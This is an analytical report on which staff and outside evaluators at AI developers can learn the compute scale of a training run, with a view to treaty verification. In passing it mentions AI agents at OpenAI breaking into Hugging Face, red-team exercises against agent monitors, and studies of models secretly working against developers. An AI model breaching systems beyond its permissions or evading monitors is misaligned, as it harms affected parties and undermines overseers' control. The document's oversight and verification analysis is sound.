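Evaluation staff load a run's checkpoints to find out what the model can do. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers typically give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some engineers test successive checkpoints during training, and others set up the servers that run the model for testing. Many testers only send prompts and read the answers. Outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them.

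### Testing checkpoints during the run

The largest developers keep their intermediate checkpoints to themselves, but a few open projects publish them. OLMo 2 and its successor OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, are good examples. OLMo 2's checkpoints have names of the form stage1-stepXXX-tokensYYYB, according to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models develop during pre-training. The name gives the stage of training, the step and the number of tokens so far in billions. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) puts the end of stage 1 at about 4 trillion tokens for the version with 7 billion parameters, so an engineer could calculate

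6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

Someone who tested these checkpoints as they arrived would have seen the run cross 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's threshold for monitored runs, at about 240 billion tokens, and 10²³ FLOP, the European Commission's threshold, at about 2.4 trillion tokens.

A label that gives only the step is less informative, because the number of tokens per step varies a good deal between models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists OLMo 3's checkpoints by stage and step, and stage 1 ends at step 1,413,814. OLMo 2's 7B model trained on 4 trillion tokens in 928,646 steps, or about 4.3 million per step. If OLMo 3 used the same number per step, its first stage covered about 6.1 trillion tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used a set of GPT-2 models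 that trained for 400,000 steps of half a million tokens, and the Pythia family, which trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million. The Pythia models therefore trained on nearly 50% more tokens in far fewer steps.

The step numbering also restarts at each stage. An engineer who tested only OLMo 3's third stage, which ends at step 11,921, would see less than 1 per cent of the steps in all three stages.

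Evaluators run these tests to draw a capability curve, a plot of test scores against the amount of training so far. It shows whether the model is still improving, and whether some ability has appeared or got worse. Progress per token usually slows as training goes on, so evaluators often choose checkpoints whose token counts grow by a roughly constant ratio. The brain-activity study used ten checkpoints between 1 billion and 4 trillion tokens, each with roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as the one before.

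Suppose that a model gains 5 points on a test every time its training tokens double. It gains 5 points between 1 and 2 trillion tokens, 2.9 between 2 and 3 trillion, and 2.1 between 3 and 4 trillion. Somebody who knew only the order of the checkpoints might think that the model was about to stop improving, but the token counts would show that the gain per doubling hadn't changed. So engineers who test checkpoints have a practical reason to want some measure of how far training has gone, though they can't tell from the curve when training will end.

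One curve also can't normally cover a whole project. AMD released its open model Instella-MoE in September 2026 with checkpoints from every major stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives an average score of 76.7 on the pre-training benchmarks and 73.2 for the final reasoning version on the post-training benchmarks. The lower score doesn't mean the model got worse, because the tests are different. A developer can easily give the two sets of tests to different people, neither of whom would then see the cumulative total.

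### Hosting the model

A developer can't hide a model's size from the engineer who sets it up for evaluation, because the engineer has to fit the model into the memory of some chips before anyone can send a prompt. A model that only answers questions doesn't need the optimiser's values that make a training checkpoint so large, but it does need all its parameters. Llama 3 405B's parameters take up 810 GB at two bytes each, and a server with eight 80 GB chips has only 640 GB, so the model needs two servers. That leaves 470 GB, some of which holds data about the text the model is working on. For every token, the software stores two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of the 126 layers, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or 68 GB for a text of 131,072 tokens, so the two servers could handle six texts of that length at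 once.

A tester who hears only that the model runs on one server learns much less, because developers often store parameters in fewer bits to save memory.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for Llama 3 405B's parameters | Most parameters that fit in 640 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 810 GB | 320 billion |
| 8 | 405 GB | 640 billion |
| 4 | 203 GB | 1.28 trillion |

These are upper limits, since the text also needs room. There is no lower limit, because a developer may run a small model on several servers to serve more testers.

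Memory gives no such limit on training compute because, like a checkpoint's size, it doesn't change as the model trains. Llama 3 405B took up the same 810 GB after 1 trillion tokens as it did at the end of training, after using more than 15 times as much compute. The engineer hosting a mixture of experts also knows how many parameters are active, because the software needs the number of experts to use for each token. Instella-MoE, for example, uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters on any token. To estimate training compute, the engineer lacks only the token count, which isn't needed to run the model.

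### Testers who only send prompts

According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many evaluations used to consist of sending a model questions as an ordinary chatbot user would. A tester who works this way sees the answers, how fast they arrive, and perhaps the price, all of which are weak evidence of training compute.

A model that gives better answers may have used less training compute than the one it replaced. Epoch AI thinks this probably happened with GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation, so a tester who judged by the name would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's compute. Epoch AI attributes this to new methods for training reasoning models, which let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without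 losing performance. As an illustration, it suggests that $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match what had taken $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat the best of them. These are outsiders' estimates, and the tenfold figure is especially rough.

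Scores also depend on how much compute the tester uses, even when the training compute is the same. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, discusses Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks. METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably do many hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts.

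The speed at which a model generates text depends on the number of active parameters, the chips, the number format and how many people are using the system, but not on how long the model trained. Even a tester who managed to work out the number of active parameters from the speed would still have to guess the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, assuming the usual 20 tokens per active parameter gives a total 20 times too low.

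Developers can also distil a large model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it. The small model is faster and cheaper to run, and its answers may be nearly as good. Price reflects compute even less directly, because a company can sell at a loss to win customers or charge more when demand is high.

### What developers gave outside evaluators

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators also worked mostly through prompts, though developers gave some of them unreleased models and confidential answers to questions. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes (the latter now the AI Security Institute) and with private groups including METR. It also said that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints and release candidates of its o3 model. A couple of early checkpoints would have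 shown the assessors that the model was changing, but not how much training separated the checkpoints.

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received access to the finished model and to a version without the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering, and OpenAI updated its answers to a risk questionnaire. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and METR connected over the internet, so METR didn't have to work out how much memory the model needed. METR's published list of what it received doesn't include a figure for training compute.

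Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October, in which evaluators spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor the companies' AI agents. Those systems deal with what agents do after training, so evaluators don't need to know the size of any training run to look for weaknesses in them.

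METR asked about scale when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4 in 2025. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models, and METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the increase in effective compute between them. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. If it rises tenfold while better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, the actual number of operations has risen only 3.3-fold. Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase but kept it out of the public version.

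METR agreed with that redaction, but said that this estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment. Information about scale is therefore useful to an evaluator who has to judge whether old safety results still apply to a new model. But a ratio is enough for that judgment, and someone who knows only the ratio can't tell whether either model exceeded a legal limit.

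### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic said the evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. Taken literally, either promise would let an evaluator see much of what the engineers monitoring a run see, including the step counter and the number of chips. The access the companies have given since is narrower, especially at OpenAI.

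Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

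Compute is not among the exclusions that Reuters lists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what may be too commercially sensitive to publish, and says that the company is giving evaluators deep access instead. METR's team can therefore probably find out how large a run was, although neither organisation has said that METR was given a total. The exclusion of architecture would make it harder to calculate compute from parameters and tokens, but it can be calculated just as well from chips, hours and utilisation. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it.

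These evaluators may not be free to disclose what they know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a kind of contract that AI companies already use with some evaluation firms, which can stop a firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A treaty that relied on evaluators as witnesses would have to override such terms.

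OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Its general list of what assessors may receive includes checkpoints, source code, training data, technical documentation and discussions with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree its task needs. OpenAI hasn't said what its assessors will learn about compute, so the last column below is inferred from their tasks.

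| Assessor | Task | What could reveal scale |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints from the run, and records of the model's attempts at tasks |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected training checkpoints and data, and records of interventions in training |
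| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Probably little |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | The model's layers and dimensions, and the progress of training |

METR's team knows from the start that it is looking at OpenAI's largest run of this kind. With the complete record of attempts, it could count the generated tokens, and if it also knew the number of active parameters, it could estimate the compute used to generate them. The terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* guarantee only that METR can sample checkpoints and attempts within agreed limits. A sample is enough to look for bad behaviour, but METR can't use it to work out the total number of tokens unless it also knows what fraction of the attempts it has seen.

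Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property, and the scale of a training run would be an obvious thing to withhold.

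Even if an employee told Apollo the size of a run, Apollo couldn't publish the figure unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. These evaluators therefore can't yet serve as a check on a declaration that the company wants to protect, and they were never meant to look for undeclared runs.

### Relabelling the checkpoints

Most evaluation work doesn't depend on knowing the scale of the run. A checkpoint gets the same test score whatever it is called, so a developer could rename the checkpoints before its evaluation staff see them. Random names would prevent staff from plotting how capability changes during training, but staff could still plot this if each name gave the percentage of the run completed. The curve would keep its shape because going from 25 to 50 per cent of the run doubles the number of tokens, just as going from 1 to 2 trillion does. If the leads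 haven't decided when the run will end, they can label checkpoints in an arbitrary unit instead. They could even label every checkpoint with half its true token count, and the curve would still look normal.

Wrong labels can go unnoticed even when nobody is trying to deceive. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) reports that in the public files for one Pythia model, the labels for steps 54,000 to 64,000 all lead to the finished model from step 143,000. A plot of test scores from those files would presumably show a jump to the finished model's level, then a drop at step 65,000. The study found the error by comparing digests, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, and finding the same code under different labels. That check wouldn't catch a developer who gave each checkpoint a different false step number but kept the checkpoints in the right order.

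Evaluation staff would still have some clues to the scale of the run. If they receive checkpoints as training produces them, the dates show how long the run has lasted. The developer could deliver checkpoints in batches instead, but it would then learn of faults or dangerous abilities later. An experienced engineer might also estimate the run's length from the scores. If comparable models acquire some skill after about 10 billion tokens, and this model acquires it after 0.1 per cent of its training, the full run would be about 10 trillion tokens long. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) looks for regularities of this kind in several families of open models. But the timing can shift with the size of the model and the mix of data, so the estimate would be rough.

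The developer would also have to remove the step and token counters that some training software saves inside the checkpoint. Evaluation needs only the parameters and the settings for running the model, so removing the counters would not affect it. The hosting engineer would still know the model's size. Somebody also has to keep the list that matches the false labels to the true ones, because when a test reveals a fault, the training leads need to know where in the run to look for its cause.

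## Which roles still see the total when access is restricted

A developer that hides the token count, the number of chips and the length of a run from its evaluation staff still needs somebody who knows each figure. How few people can know them depends on how strictly the company can divide its work and still train a large model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (2026), sets out a detailed scheme for dividing it. The scheme is meant to protect the techniques behind AI models from theft, not to hide the size of a run. The paper counts scaling-law results among the techniques worth protecting, but applying its scheme to scale is an inference.

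### RAND's security levels

The scheme has five levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000, while level 5 might stop a state that puts 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion into one operation. Compartmentalisation begins at level 2 and gets stricter at higher levels.

The RAND team illustrates the levels with a fictional company where one team has invented a training recipe that saves a great deal of compute. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, which relies on an informal need-to-know rule, the researcher asks her manager, and the head of the training team sends a summary.

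At level 3 the teams have codewords, ALPINE for training and SUMMIT for data, and software enforces the boundary between them. Someone cleared for ALPINE writes a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the recipe. The summary goes through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent SUMMIT anything. At level 4 two ALPINE staff must approve the transfer, each team's files have separate encryption keys, and the summary carries a marker that identifies its recipient. At level 5 the teams work in separate secure buildings. The researcher receiving the summary doesn't know who works in ALPINE, and two people hand it over on removable media.

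The summary works because the researcher needs to know how efficiency changes but does not need the recipe. For each job around a training run, one can likewise ask whether a summary could replace the total.

Level 2 would mostly stop staff from learning the total by accident. Evaluators, storage engineers and scaling-law researchers would lose access to the run's tracking page unless a manager thought they needed it. The engineers who launch the run would still see the configuration, and on-call engineers would still see the scheduler. But access would depend on managers' judgement, so anyone with a plausible reason to ask for the token budget would probably get it.

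Level 3 would make that harder. A summary is enough for most evaluators, who need only the order of the checkpoints, and for storage engineers, who need file sizes and writing speeds. A researcher who fits a scaling law can send the formula to a lead without learning the target. But an on-call engineer who has to find a broken server needs more than a summary, as does an engineer watching the loss. Level 3 also includes temporary access, which ends when a task does. That could limit the engineer watching the loss to access during their own shifts, though the step counter would still show how far the run had progressed between shifts.

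Level 4 mainly affects administrators. Separate keys would prevent storage engineers from reading the token counters in checkpoints. Cluster engineers could lose access to the training logs but would still see the list of servers on the job.

At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them. This would stop someone from preparing data one week and watching the run the next. A training lead would still know the total, because the lead has to choose it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the one-compartment rule is particularly difficult for AI research, since researchers often have to combine knowledge from several fields.

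Strict security can also increase the number of people who see the total. Level 4 calls for compulsory holidays and job rotation, so that a stand-in can notice any misuse. It also requires two people, or a team, for access to the most sensitive material. Level 5 bans remote work, so if a run needs monitoring at night, someone must be on site to do it. Keeping one engineer there for all 168 hours of the week takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or five in practice. If two must always be present, it takes nine.

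Formal compartments also have lists of everyone authorised to enter, so a verifier who obtained the list for a training compartment would know whom to interview. But level 4 includes planting slightly altered copies of training recipes or settings to identify leakers. A witness who had seen only an altered copy might honestly report a wrong figure, and the developer might be able to trace the report to them.

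A developer's willingness to go this far depends on the expense and disruption involved. The RAND team expects levels 1 and 2 to be cheap, level 3 to cause noticeable friction, and levels 4 and 5 to change how a company works. Secure buildings and vetted staff can take years to arrange and may require government help. A state hiding a run could provide that help, but a company acting alone would struggle. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such security is worth the lost productivity. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research, so these views about what researchers could do without come mostly from security specialists.

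### Secrecy inside the laboratories

News coverage from 2025 and 2026 shows developers using parts of this scheme but doesn't reveal who could see the size of a training run. OpenAI tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times story based on unnamed sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* calls the practice "information tenting". During work on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, project staff could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance.

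The controls frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. City AM also reports that OpenAI now develops sensitive projects in isolated, offline environments. These accounts probably all draw on the Financial Times story, so they don't confirm one another, and none of them includes a measure of the slowdown.

Meta's TBD Lab works near Mark Zuckerberg's desk in an area that requires a special badge, and the internal organisation chart doesn't show its members' names, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s Elite AI Unit Sparks Tension With Old Guard*, a Wall Street Journal story from 2025. Some employees saw the measures as a sign of new status divisions. Meta called the story false and exaggerated. A verifier who relied on a chart like that would miss the people most likely to know about the largest runs.

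Other evidence suggests that information still spreads widely. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a November 2026 Reuters story in The Indian Express, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

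Both descriptions may be accurate, since a company can restrict access to a few projects and leave the rest open. The story doesn't establish whether launch configurations were in the shared repository. If they were, many engineers could have looked up the planned size of a run. The repository's size used to offer some protection, but AI agents can now search it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that internal AI tools may show restricted information to staff who aren't cleared for it.

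The story also suggests why companies hesitate to restrict access. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition prevents AI leaders from giving up speed for security. In August, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of The Indian Express' sources. That is a large commitment, though it covers defence against hackers as well as limits on what employees can see.

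People who know about a run may also be unwilling to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. They deny it, and OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, another Wall Street Journal story. Korbak is a party to the dispute, but a whistleblower programme would have to deal with the same fear. RAND's level 2 includes protected channels for whistleblowers, so tight security doesn't have to rule out such channels.

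### Training across several clusters

A developer could also reduce what its engineers see by spreading a run over several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way because no single cluster had enough compute, its chief system architect said in the recorded conversation about that run.

Suppose a developer uses five clusters, each with 20,000 H100s, for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Each cluster performs

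20,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (7.78 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and the whole run takes 3.1 × 10²⁶. An engineer who saw only one site would put the run below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, when it was really three times above it. Splitting the run would make no difference under the EU's threshold or the draft treaty's ban, because one site's share already exceeds both.

The engineer would probably realise that other sites were involved, because a fault elsewhere could stall the local chips, but would find it harder to count the sites. With Meta's method of combining gradients, each chip sends 1.6 times the size of its share if there are five groups, 1.8 times if there are ten and 1.9 times if there are twenty. The traffic per chip therefore differs by less than 6 per cent between ten groups and twenty.

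Splitting a run hides the total from local crews, but a coordinating team still has to see all the sites. Whoever divides each batch of text among the sites must know how many there are and how fast each one works. The engineers who restart the run after a failure must bring every site back to the same step. OpenAI's architect recalled that the team had to change how it managed the state of the training, and that many separate pieces of work had to come together in a short time.

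Newer methods let sites train together with less communication. DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 398*, Clark describes a later version called Streaming DiLoCo, which needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth and produces models of similar quality. The sites exchange only part of the model at a time and keep training meanwhile. They also send each number in 4 bits instead of 32, which alone cuts the traffic eightfold.

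With this method, local engineers would see far less traffic to other sites, and their chips would spend less time waiting for those sites. The engineers could mistake their part of a large run for a small run. They would still know the number of parameters, because each site trains a copy of the model. Clark points out that much AI policy relies on monitoring large data centres, and distributed training undermines that approach.

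The evidence for this so far comes from small models and doesn't show that the method works for the largest runs. In its real tests, DeepMind trained models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training the largest would take about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the draft treaty's lowest threshold. Efficiency simulations went up to 100 billion parameters. The company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model using an open-source variant of DiLoCo.

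The DeepMind researchers listed tuning the method for different model sizes and numbers of copies as work still to do. Whoever does that tuning for a real run has to know how many copies there are. Someone also has to give each site different data, and that person can add up the tokens. So even a loosely connected run has a few people at the centre who can work out its total compute, although staff at the individual sites would be poor sources for that figure.

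### AI agents in place of staff

Automation could leave no operations staff who know the scale of a training run. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. The figure covers all research and development, so it doesn't measure how many people still watch a training run.

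AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before an analyst sees them, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. On-call work for training runs could be automated in a similar way, since software already handles many hardware failures without waking anyone. OpenAI's chief system architect said that for the next tenfold increase in compute he most wanted better fault tolerance, so that his team would no longer bear the burden of keeping such a massive run going.

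If agents took the night and weekend shifts, a developer might need only one or two people, instead of five, to watch a run around the clock. It would still need a person to set the compute budget and to decide whether to extend a run that was going badly. OpenAI aims to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Such a system might also propose the budget, but somebody would presumably still have to approve the use of tens of thousands of chips for months.

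People also have to check what the agents have done. Hindustan Times reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI researchers read the agents' written reasoning to find out what had happened. People investigating agents that operated a training run would probably learn how many chips the run used and how far it had got. But a developer can choose those investigators after the event, and a run without serious incidents might have none. Automation is therefore a bigger problem for a witness programme than splitting the run, since splitting creates new jobs for people who need an overview.

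### Counting names on a contributor list

The credits for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could process images, give a rough idea of how many people worked close to the training run before all this. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) groups contributors by function. Three of the groups dealt directly with the running of the training job:

| Function | Names |
|---|---|
| Compute cluster scaling | 5 |
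| Hardware correctness | 4 |
| Training run babysitting | 9 |
| Less one person on two lists | −1 |
| Total | 17 |

Adding the 12 people credited with distributed training infrastructure raises the total only to 24, because five of them are already in the count.

This count may include people who didn't know the run's scale. Someone who tested chips for faults may never have learned how long the run would last, and someone who expanded the cluster may have known its capacity but not how much of it the run used. The count also leaves out people who may have known. OpenAI lists no storage or scaling-law team, and it thanks Microsoft Azure for designing and managing infrastructure without naming any of the staff involved. Executives and finance staff who approved the spending could also have known. GPT-4V also extended GPT-4, whose credits list 24 people as babysitters of the pre-training run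 alone.

The overlaps between lists may be more informative than the total number of names. Eight of the nine babysitters appear elsewhere in the credits, and three of them were among the project's five research leads. Four also worked on the data, and three of those four worked on evaluation data too. So in 2023, some of the people watching the run also did jobs that a strict scheme would separate. A developer can reduce the number of people who know the scale of a run by giving several jobs to one trusted person, which is the opposite of compartmentalisation.

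Participants in the GPT-4.5 conversation thought that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, which originally took hundreds. This was an offhand estimate, though it came from people who had done the work. The estimate is for a team that can use everything OpenAI has since built and learned, and it presumably excludes the staff who keep the data centre running. A run at a new scale needs more people, because systems that worked before start to fail.

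Repeating an old training run could still break an agreement. Epoch AI estimates that compute increases 100-fold with each generation. Applying that to GPT-3 gives roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, about 30 times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. By the insiders' estimate, a team small enough to fit in a meeting room could train such a model.

That difference in numbers greatly affects the chance of whistleblowing. If each person who knows about a forbidden run has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 98 per cent with 200 people, 29 per cent with 17 and 10 per cent with five. The true chance for a small group may be lower still, because a developer can pick its members for loyalty, the other factor that Baker and colleagues name.

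The table below sorts the roles by whether a developer could hide the total from the people in them and still have them do their jobs. It assumes that people fill these roles. If AI agents took over a role, its place in the table would no longer guarantee that a person knows the total.

| Role | Can the developer withhold the total? | What the person still sees, or what withholding costs |
|---|---|---|
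| Training lead who sets or changes the compute budget | Unavoidable | Planned and actual total |
| Whoever sets the length of the run (often a lead) | Unavoidable | Planned total |
| Engineer on watch | Unavoidable for the total so far | Progress and speed; the planned total can be withheld, but diagnosis becomes slower |
| Reliability and scheduling engineers, single cluster | Unavoidable as a rough estimate | Chips and hours on each job |
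| Coordinators of a run across several sites | Unavoidable | Number of sites and the work each one does |
| Reliability engineers at one site of a split run | Avoidable at a cost | Their own site's share; training across sites is more complex |
| Engineer who tunes the layout and launches the job | Avoidable at a cost | Parameters, chips and tokens per step; a lead must control the run's length separately |
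| Scaling-law researcher who checks forecasts against the run | Avoidable at a cost | A lead has to do the checking, and errors take longer to explain |
| Storage engineers | Avoidable at a cost | Size and timing of checkpoints; the developer has to buy spare capacity or accept slower fault-finding |
| Scaling-law researcher who only fits curves | Avoidable | Small runs, and perhaps the order of magnitude of the large one |
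| Engineer who hosts the model for evaluation | Avoidable | Total and active parameters |
| Testers who send prompts | Avoidable | The model's answers and speed |
| Outside evaluators | Avoidable | Whatever the developer agrees to show them |

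## Which roles would also understand what the run is for

The engineers who keep a large cluster running can't avoid learning roughly how much computing a job uses, but a verifier may also need someone who can explain what the computing was for. An engineer might know that the chips are training a model rather than serving one to users, or that the model is general-purpose rather than, say, a weather model. They might also know which project or customer the run belongs to, or that it breaks a rule or contradicts a declaration. An engineer can easily know one of these things without the others.

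### What gives the purpose away

Infrastructure staff would almost certainly notice that a job is training, because one failure usually stops the whole job. When a model is answering users, its copies run mostly independently, so a broken server affects only its share of the traffic. Storage engineers see regular checkpoints during training, whereas servers that only answer questions read the model at start-up and write little back. An electrician has the weakest evidence, the pattern of the electrical load. Baker and colleagues think that measurements such as power draw may distinguish AI development from deployment but are too coarse to check rules about particular kinds of development.

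The training data is the best guide to whether the model is general-purpose. The people who assemble the data filter it and set the proportions, so they have to know whether it consists of web pages, code and textbooks or of radar images. An engineer who launches the run may see only file paths, but the configuration also contains the vocabulary. A weather model would have no use for a vocabulary like Llama 3's, so the engineer can tell from it that the run is training a language model, but not how broad the training is.

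Evaluators can tell whether the model is general-purpose by asking it for a poem, a proof and a diagnosis. The choice of tests is also a clue, since a developer wouldn't test a speech transcriber on writing Python. A developer could limit what testers learn by giving each one a single kind of task. A contractor who sees only chess positions, for example, would have no reason to think the model does anything else.

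Staff usually learn which project a job belongs to from a label, such as the job's name, the account that pays for it or the title of a meeting. Scheduling engineers need some label to enforce quotas and priorities. The Swiss supercomputing centre's staff knew that the servers they moved by hand were for Apertus, though the scheduler would have worked just as well with a code name. Finance staff may know which customer is paying without knowing what the chips are used for.

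The draft treaty's limit is a fixed public number, so someone who knows roughly how large a run is can recognise a breach, unless the run falls under an exception. A false declaration is harder to spot, because a person has to know both the true figure and the declared one. Lawyers and compliance staff may write the declaration using a number from an engineering lead and believe the number is correct.

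The people certain to know that a declaration is false are those who order it, those who supply the false number and any specialists who help to fool the technical checks. The specialists may know little about the size of the run, but they come from a small field. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to report.

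### Whether knowledge of scale and purpose go together

It is only partly true that infrastructure staff know the scale of a run well but its purpose poorly, and that testers who only send prompts know its purpose well but its scale poorly.

Infrastructure staff nearly always know that the job was training. A tester knows what a model can do, but not necessarily what a particular run was for, since the developer might have trained the model from scratch last month or fine-tuned one that it downloaded. A verifier who interviewed both would still need something to connect their accounts, such as a code name that appears both in the scheduler and on the tester's login page. The developer could prevent this connection by using a different name in each place.

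Training leads know both the scale and the purpose of a run. The engineer who hosts a model for evaluation knows its size and can also send it prompts. Whoever launches a reinforcement-learning run has to connect the model to its tasks, and a set of programming problems and mathematical proofs reveals a good deal about what the run is for. People who hold several jobs at once, as some did at OpenAI in 2023, may also know both, so knowledge of scale and purpose would be much more sharply divided in a company that strictly compartmentalizes its work.

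### Innocent reasons for a large load

Someone who knows only that a cluster ran at full power for ten weeks can't show that it trained a large model. At 40 per cent utilisation, Meta's 16,384 chips perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. The developer could have spent all of it on small experiments, running 128 jobs at a time, each on 128 chips for two days. That makes 4,480 runs of 8.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, each below the draft treaty's threshold for monitored runs. The electricity bill would be about the same as for one large run. A scheduling engineer would notice the difference immediately, and so would a technician, because a dead chip would stop 127 others instead of 16,383.

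The chips might also be serving customers. Scher and colleagues would start their monitoring by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and they would initially give inspectors continuous physical access for this. A rough calculation can help as well. Suppose the cluster runs Llama 3 405B at 10 per cent utilisation, since generating text is usually less efficient than training. At 2 FLOP per parameter it would handle

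(16,384 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.10) ÷ (2 × 4.05 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2 million tokens per second

or about 170 billion a day. With a million daily users, that is 170,000 tokens each, which would be strange for ordinary chat but not for people whose coding agents work all day. Staff who handle billing or user traffic could say whether customers on that scale exist.

Sample generation is harder to classify. It looks much like serving customers, except that the text goes into storage and the load doesn't have to drop at night. The engineers who run the servers could truthfully testify that they weren't training anything, even if the European Commission would count the work towards a model's training compute.

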